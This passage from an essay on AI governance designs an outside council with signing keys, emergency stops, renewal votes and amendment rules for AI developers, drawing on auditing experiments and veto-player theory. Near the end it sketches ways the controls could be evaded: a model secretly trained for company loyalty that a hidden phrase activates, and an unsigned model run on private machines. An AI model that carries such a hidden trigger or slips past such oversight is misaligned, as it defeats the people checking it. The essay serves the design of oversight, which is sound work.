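The best evidence concerns who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system. Under the new system, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common pool, and engineers repeated a fifth of their measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by 80 percent, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditors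 who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

The new audits cost 45,000 rupees each, compared with about 24,000 under the old system. As Duflo and colleagues point out, a full audit costs around 40,000 rupees, so many of the cheaper auditors had probably skipped measurements. The experiment changed everything at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the funding alone. A second auditor can also measure the true level of pollution, while two honest testers may disagree about whether a model favours its maker.

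The best remedy for capture is outside funding combined with random assignment of testers and repeated tests. The next best is having different parties appoint council members. Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses the testers and pays the council. Staggered terms are easy to adopt and worth adding, but they only delay capture.

### Deadlock

These remedies make council members more independent, and so more likely to disagree. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before a change can be made. Each veto player accepts only changes it prefers to the status quo, so adding more of them can shrink the set of changes they all accept but never enlarge it.

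Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how cautiously a model handles dangerous requests. The current model is at 2, which turns out to be much too low. The safety officer wants 9, the council wants 6 and the chief executive wants 3. Each accepts any new setting closer to their own preference than 2 is. The officer and the council would accept anything between 2 and 10, but the chief executive would accept nothing above 4. If all three must agree, the setting can't rise above 4, and if the chief executive wanted 1, it couldn't rise at all.

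If the chief executive, the safety officer and the council can each veto a decision, the council makes no difference when its preference lies between the other two. Tsebelis says that the others have "absorbed" such a veto player. If the safety officer instead signed whatever the chief executive wanted, the council would be the only independent check. A developer should therefore choose council members whose views its existing approvers lack, not just add more approvers.

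In Tsebelis's view, stability is good or bad depending on whether the present state is worth keeping. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, the predominant view is that governments with more veto players keep their commitments better but adapt more slowly. Vetoes over changes to an AI model therefore protect users from harmful changes to a good model but hinder repairs to a dangerous one.

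The simplest remedy for deadlock is to replace unanimity with a majority or a larger fixed share of votes. The European Union did this for many decisions in 1987 and completed its single market within five years. Its rules had already allowed such votes, but an informal agreement had made unanimity the norm. An AI council that needs three votes out of five could fall into the same habit if members were reluctant to outvote each other. The drawback of majority voting is that a single member who has seen a real danger can be outvoted.

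Majority voting does not help if the developer refuses to change a dangerous model. To handle that case, the council's approval has to expire, so that the developer needs fresh consent to keep using the model. A deadlock then ends the model's use, which gives the developer a reason to negotiate. The internet's root zone already works this way, since its signatures lapse unless the key holders meet again.

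Consent to continue gives more power to members who want the model gone. If three of five must vote to renew, any three can end its use by doing nothing, and if four must vote, any two can. Absences can also end it by accident. If each member is away 10 percent of the time, as assumed earlier, a council that met quarterly to vote on renewal would have three or more members absent from at least one meeting in about 3.4 percent of years. Letting members vote at any time during the preceding month would nearly eliminate that risk. The servers could also return to an older approved model when approval lapses, so that users do not lose the service entirely.

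A developer should need the council's consent whenever it changes a model, and once a year to keep running it. Weekly renewal would catch a dangerous model sooner, but council members would soon approve renewals without reviewing the model.

### Emergencies

If a model starts helping people make weapons on a Saturday night, someone has to be able to stop it quickly, without waiting for its annual renewal. Stopping it should take fewer keys than starting it.

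The results below assume that five council members judge independently, each with a 70 percent chance of recognising a real emergency and a 1 percent chance each month of raising a false alarm.

| Keys needed to stop | Real emergency missed | False stop in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| Two | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Three | 16% | 0.001% |

Three keys is a sensible requirement for approving a new model, but if an emergency stop also required three, the council would miss about one emergency in six. More false stops are worth accepting because a false stop usually interrupts service for some hours, after which the developer can restore it, while the harm from a missed emergency may be permanent. Requiring only one key goes too far because it would produce at least one false stop in 45 percent of years. It would also let the most alarmed member decide for everyone, which is the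 unilateralist's curse in reverse, and let one member blackmail the developer.

Requiring two keys to stop a model already in use is a reasonable compromise, provided the stop expires after a few days unless a third member agrees to extend it. One key is enough to hold back a change that has not yet taken effect, because users still have the existing model. Stopping a model can also be dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that every country's military will eventually depend wholly on AI for protection. Where people depend on a system that heavily, the stop should switch them to an older approved version.

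Another option is to delay every change. The developer announces a change, and it takes effect after, say, seven days unless the council objects. Members don't have to meet about harmless changes, and outsiders have time to warn them about harmful ones. But silence counts as consent, so the method fails if nobody is watching. Urgent repairs also have to wait the full week, so delay suits planned changes to a specification better than repairs.

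The most important feature of an emergency override is what happens if nobody ratifies it afterwards. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can end it only with a resolution that the president may veto. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later. An AI developer's override should therefore lapse unless the council ratifies it, and the developer should not be able to renew it alone.

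A time limit does not guarantee compliance. In 2011 the Obama administration continued bombing Libya past the 60-day limit by arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". A council's rules should list what an override permits, such as tightening a filter or restoring an old model, instead of relying on the word "emergency". They must also specify what happens when an override lapses. If a temporary filter disappears because the council failed to meet, the original danger returns. The servers should therefore switch to the older approved model, even though users may lose a newer one because of the council's delay.

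### Changing the rule itself

An executive who can't get a change approved can try to remove the approval requirement. Suppose a council approves a harmful change 0.12 percent of the time, as in the earlier calculation for three votes out of five, but the company's board would agree to abolish the council 5 percent of the time. Most of the risk to users then comes from the board, so improving the council's judgement would hardly reduce it.

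The Federal Trade Commission's independence depended on a statute and a 1935 Supreme Court precedent upholding it, until six justices ended that independence. On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to leave Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while she contests Trump's attempt to remove her. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's view that any removal of the Federal Reserve's protection "must occur through the legislative process". That would require both houses of Congress and normally the president, which is much harder than sending a dismissal letter. The two bodies now have very different protection, although their statutes have similar wording.

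People who cannot change a rule may find a way around it. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees that France's right-wing government wanted, the government put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A council's rules therefore have to cover every route to a rejected change, including the system prompt and the servers' list of valid keys.

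The best remedy is to require more consent for amending the rules than for using them, plus public notice and the agreement of someone outside both the company and the council. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general already includes such an outsider. The drawback is that mistakes in the rules also become harder to correct. A fixed review every few years would make the parties look for such mistakes, but the old rules should stay in force if they can't agree on new ones. Otherwise an executive could remove the council by refusing every proposal until the rules expired.

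### Unelected key holders

A rule this hard to change gives lasting power to a few people whom the public never elected. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes a similar objection to AI companies. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable biological weapons, but argues that fear of misuse is leading society to let a few private companies decide who may do advanced research and what they may study. After Anthropic secretly limited what its model would do for some developers, Konwinski's main complaint was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Giving that decision to a council would answer the complaint only if the council had more right to make the decision than the company did.

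Choosing good members would not be enough to make a council safe. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that even the wisest leader is a single point of failure, and that concentrated influence gives people more reason to fight over it. People would have the same reason to fight over a powerful council.

How a council chooses trusted people can also favour those who already have power. *Proposal*, an online post, suggests that selected organisations test new models before release and publish their opinions, and that a large majority of them might later have to approve each release. One commenter objected that "trustworthy" would in practice mean connected to established institutions, which would gain months of access that others lacked. The post's author suggested rotating the organisations, but the commenter replied that they would still come from a small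 group with similar goals. Council members should therefore be able to test a model but not use it for their own work. This removes the advantage of early access, but members may still share a similar outlook.

Konwinski would rather see many competing systems and proposes a research commons that gives scientists outside the big companies enough computing power, money and access to models to work on the most advanced AI. Konwinski compares this to the internet's open protocols, which let people build products without asking a telephone company for permission, and adds that more independent researchers would find more mistakes. Competition also lets users switch if one company makes its model worse.

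However, users can leave only if they notice the change, and a model with a hidden loyalty would give them little reason to switch. Competitors may also fall too far behind to offer a real alternative. Cotra argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Keeping several companies level would be difficult, and a closer race would leave each of them less time for safety. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. *Extreme power concentration* adds that freely available models still run on hardware that a few companies control.

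Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that make it hard for the chief executive to secretly train them to do otherwise. Both rules would need a third party to check compliance. Even a policy aimed mainly at spreading power therefore seems to need an outside check. Having many developers is compatible with having a council for each one.

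The objection is strongest against a council that can direct what a developer builds. A council that can only refuse changes or stop a model has less power, though a threat to refuse can still win concessions. Requiring written reasons for every refusal would expose such bargaining. But full reasons could reveal trade secrets or security flaws, so the council would have to delay publishing some of them.

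### Rules for the running example

In the running example, suppose five separate bodies each appoint one member of the outside council for a single five-year term, with one term ending each year. Only a court can remove a member early. All developers pay into a fund that covers the members' salaries, a small staff and the outside testers. The servers run only what has the required signatures.

| What changes | Who must agree |
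|---|---|
| Training data and reward | Two of the developer's staff; the council's testers can inspect the records |
| Model weights | The developer and three council members, after an outside test; approval lasts a year |
| Specification | The developer and three council members, after 30 days' public notice |
| System prompt | One of the developer's staff and one of the council's, who refers anything beyond a routine edit to the members |
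| Safeguards | To loosen, the developer and three members; to tighten, the same two staff as for a prompt, for seven days unless three members ratify |
| Release and access | To widen, the developer and three members; to narrow, the developer alone for seven days unless three members ratify |
| These rules | The developer, four members and the attorney general, after 90 days' notice |

Any one member can delay a change once, for 72 hours. Any two can move users to the older approved model for 72 hours, and a third must agree to extend this. The developer can do the same without waiting for the council. The safety officer and the chief executive both sign the developer's side of a weights change.

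A disloyal chief executive might say that giving the company's instructions more weight will cure erratic answers. The council's testers can check by giving the old and new models the same 100 conflicts between the company and a user. If the old model sides with the company in 40 and the new one in 75, the council members can see that the new model is also more loyal to the company. They can then refuse the model or ask for one that is consistent without being more loyal.

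The chief executive can't use the prompt instead, because the council's staff must sign it, and can't call the retraining an emergency, because no emergency power covers new weights. Removing the council would take the votes of four of its own members. The two remaining routes are to train in a loyalty that only a secret phrase activates, which might pass the test, and to run the new model privately on machines that don't check signatures. To guard against the second, the council needs the right to inspect the company's other computers as well as its public servers. Cotra's rule on selling internal models would help, but only if inspectors could find a model the company had not declared.

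Suppose the chief executive has captured the council by winning over three of its five members. They can approve the change, and the other two can delay it by only a few days. The 30 days' notice and the published test results would still let employees, journalists and the attorney general object, but none of them could stop the change under these rules. The captured members can't extend their terms, since that takes four votes. If the appointing bodies remain honest, the chief executive loses the majority when the first of the three terms ends, between one and three years later, but a model could do great damage before then.

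If every new model required four votes, the chief executive would have to capture one more member. But two members could then block any repair that needs new weights, which matters if a rival company has captured both members. The better rule is to require four votes for changes to whom the model obeys and three for everything else. The council's staff would decide which threshold applies, but any member could insist on four.

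Suppose a researcher finds, late on a Saturday, that an odd string of characters makes the model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer's duty engineer and a member of the council's staff sign an urgent repair, a filter that blocks the string, and it takes effect within minutes. If variants of the string still work, the developer or two council members can switch users to the older model after someone checks that it doesn't have the same flaw. If the older model does have the flaw, the only safe choice is to turn the service off.

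The permanent repair requires retraining, testing and three votes. If that takes three weeks, the members must ratify the filter in the first week, or the servers will switch to the older model. Staff have to be available all night for this to work, which is probably the arrangement's largest running cost. A small developer could share these staff with other companies through the common fund, but one bribed employee could then approve routine prompt edits at several companies.
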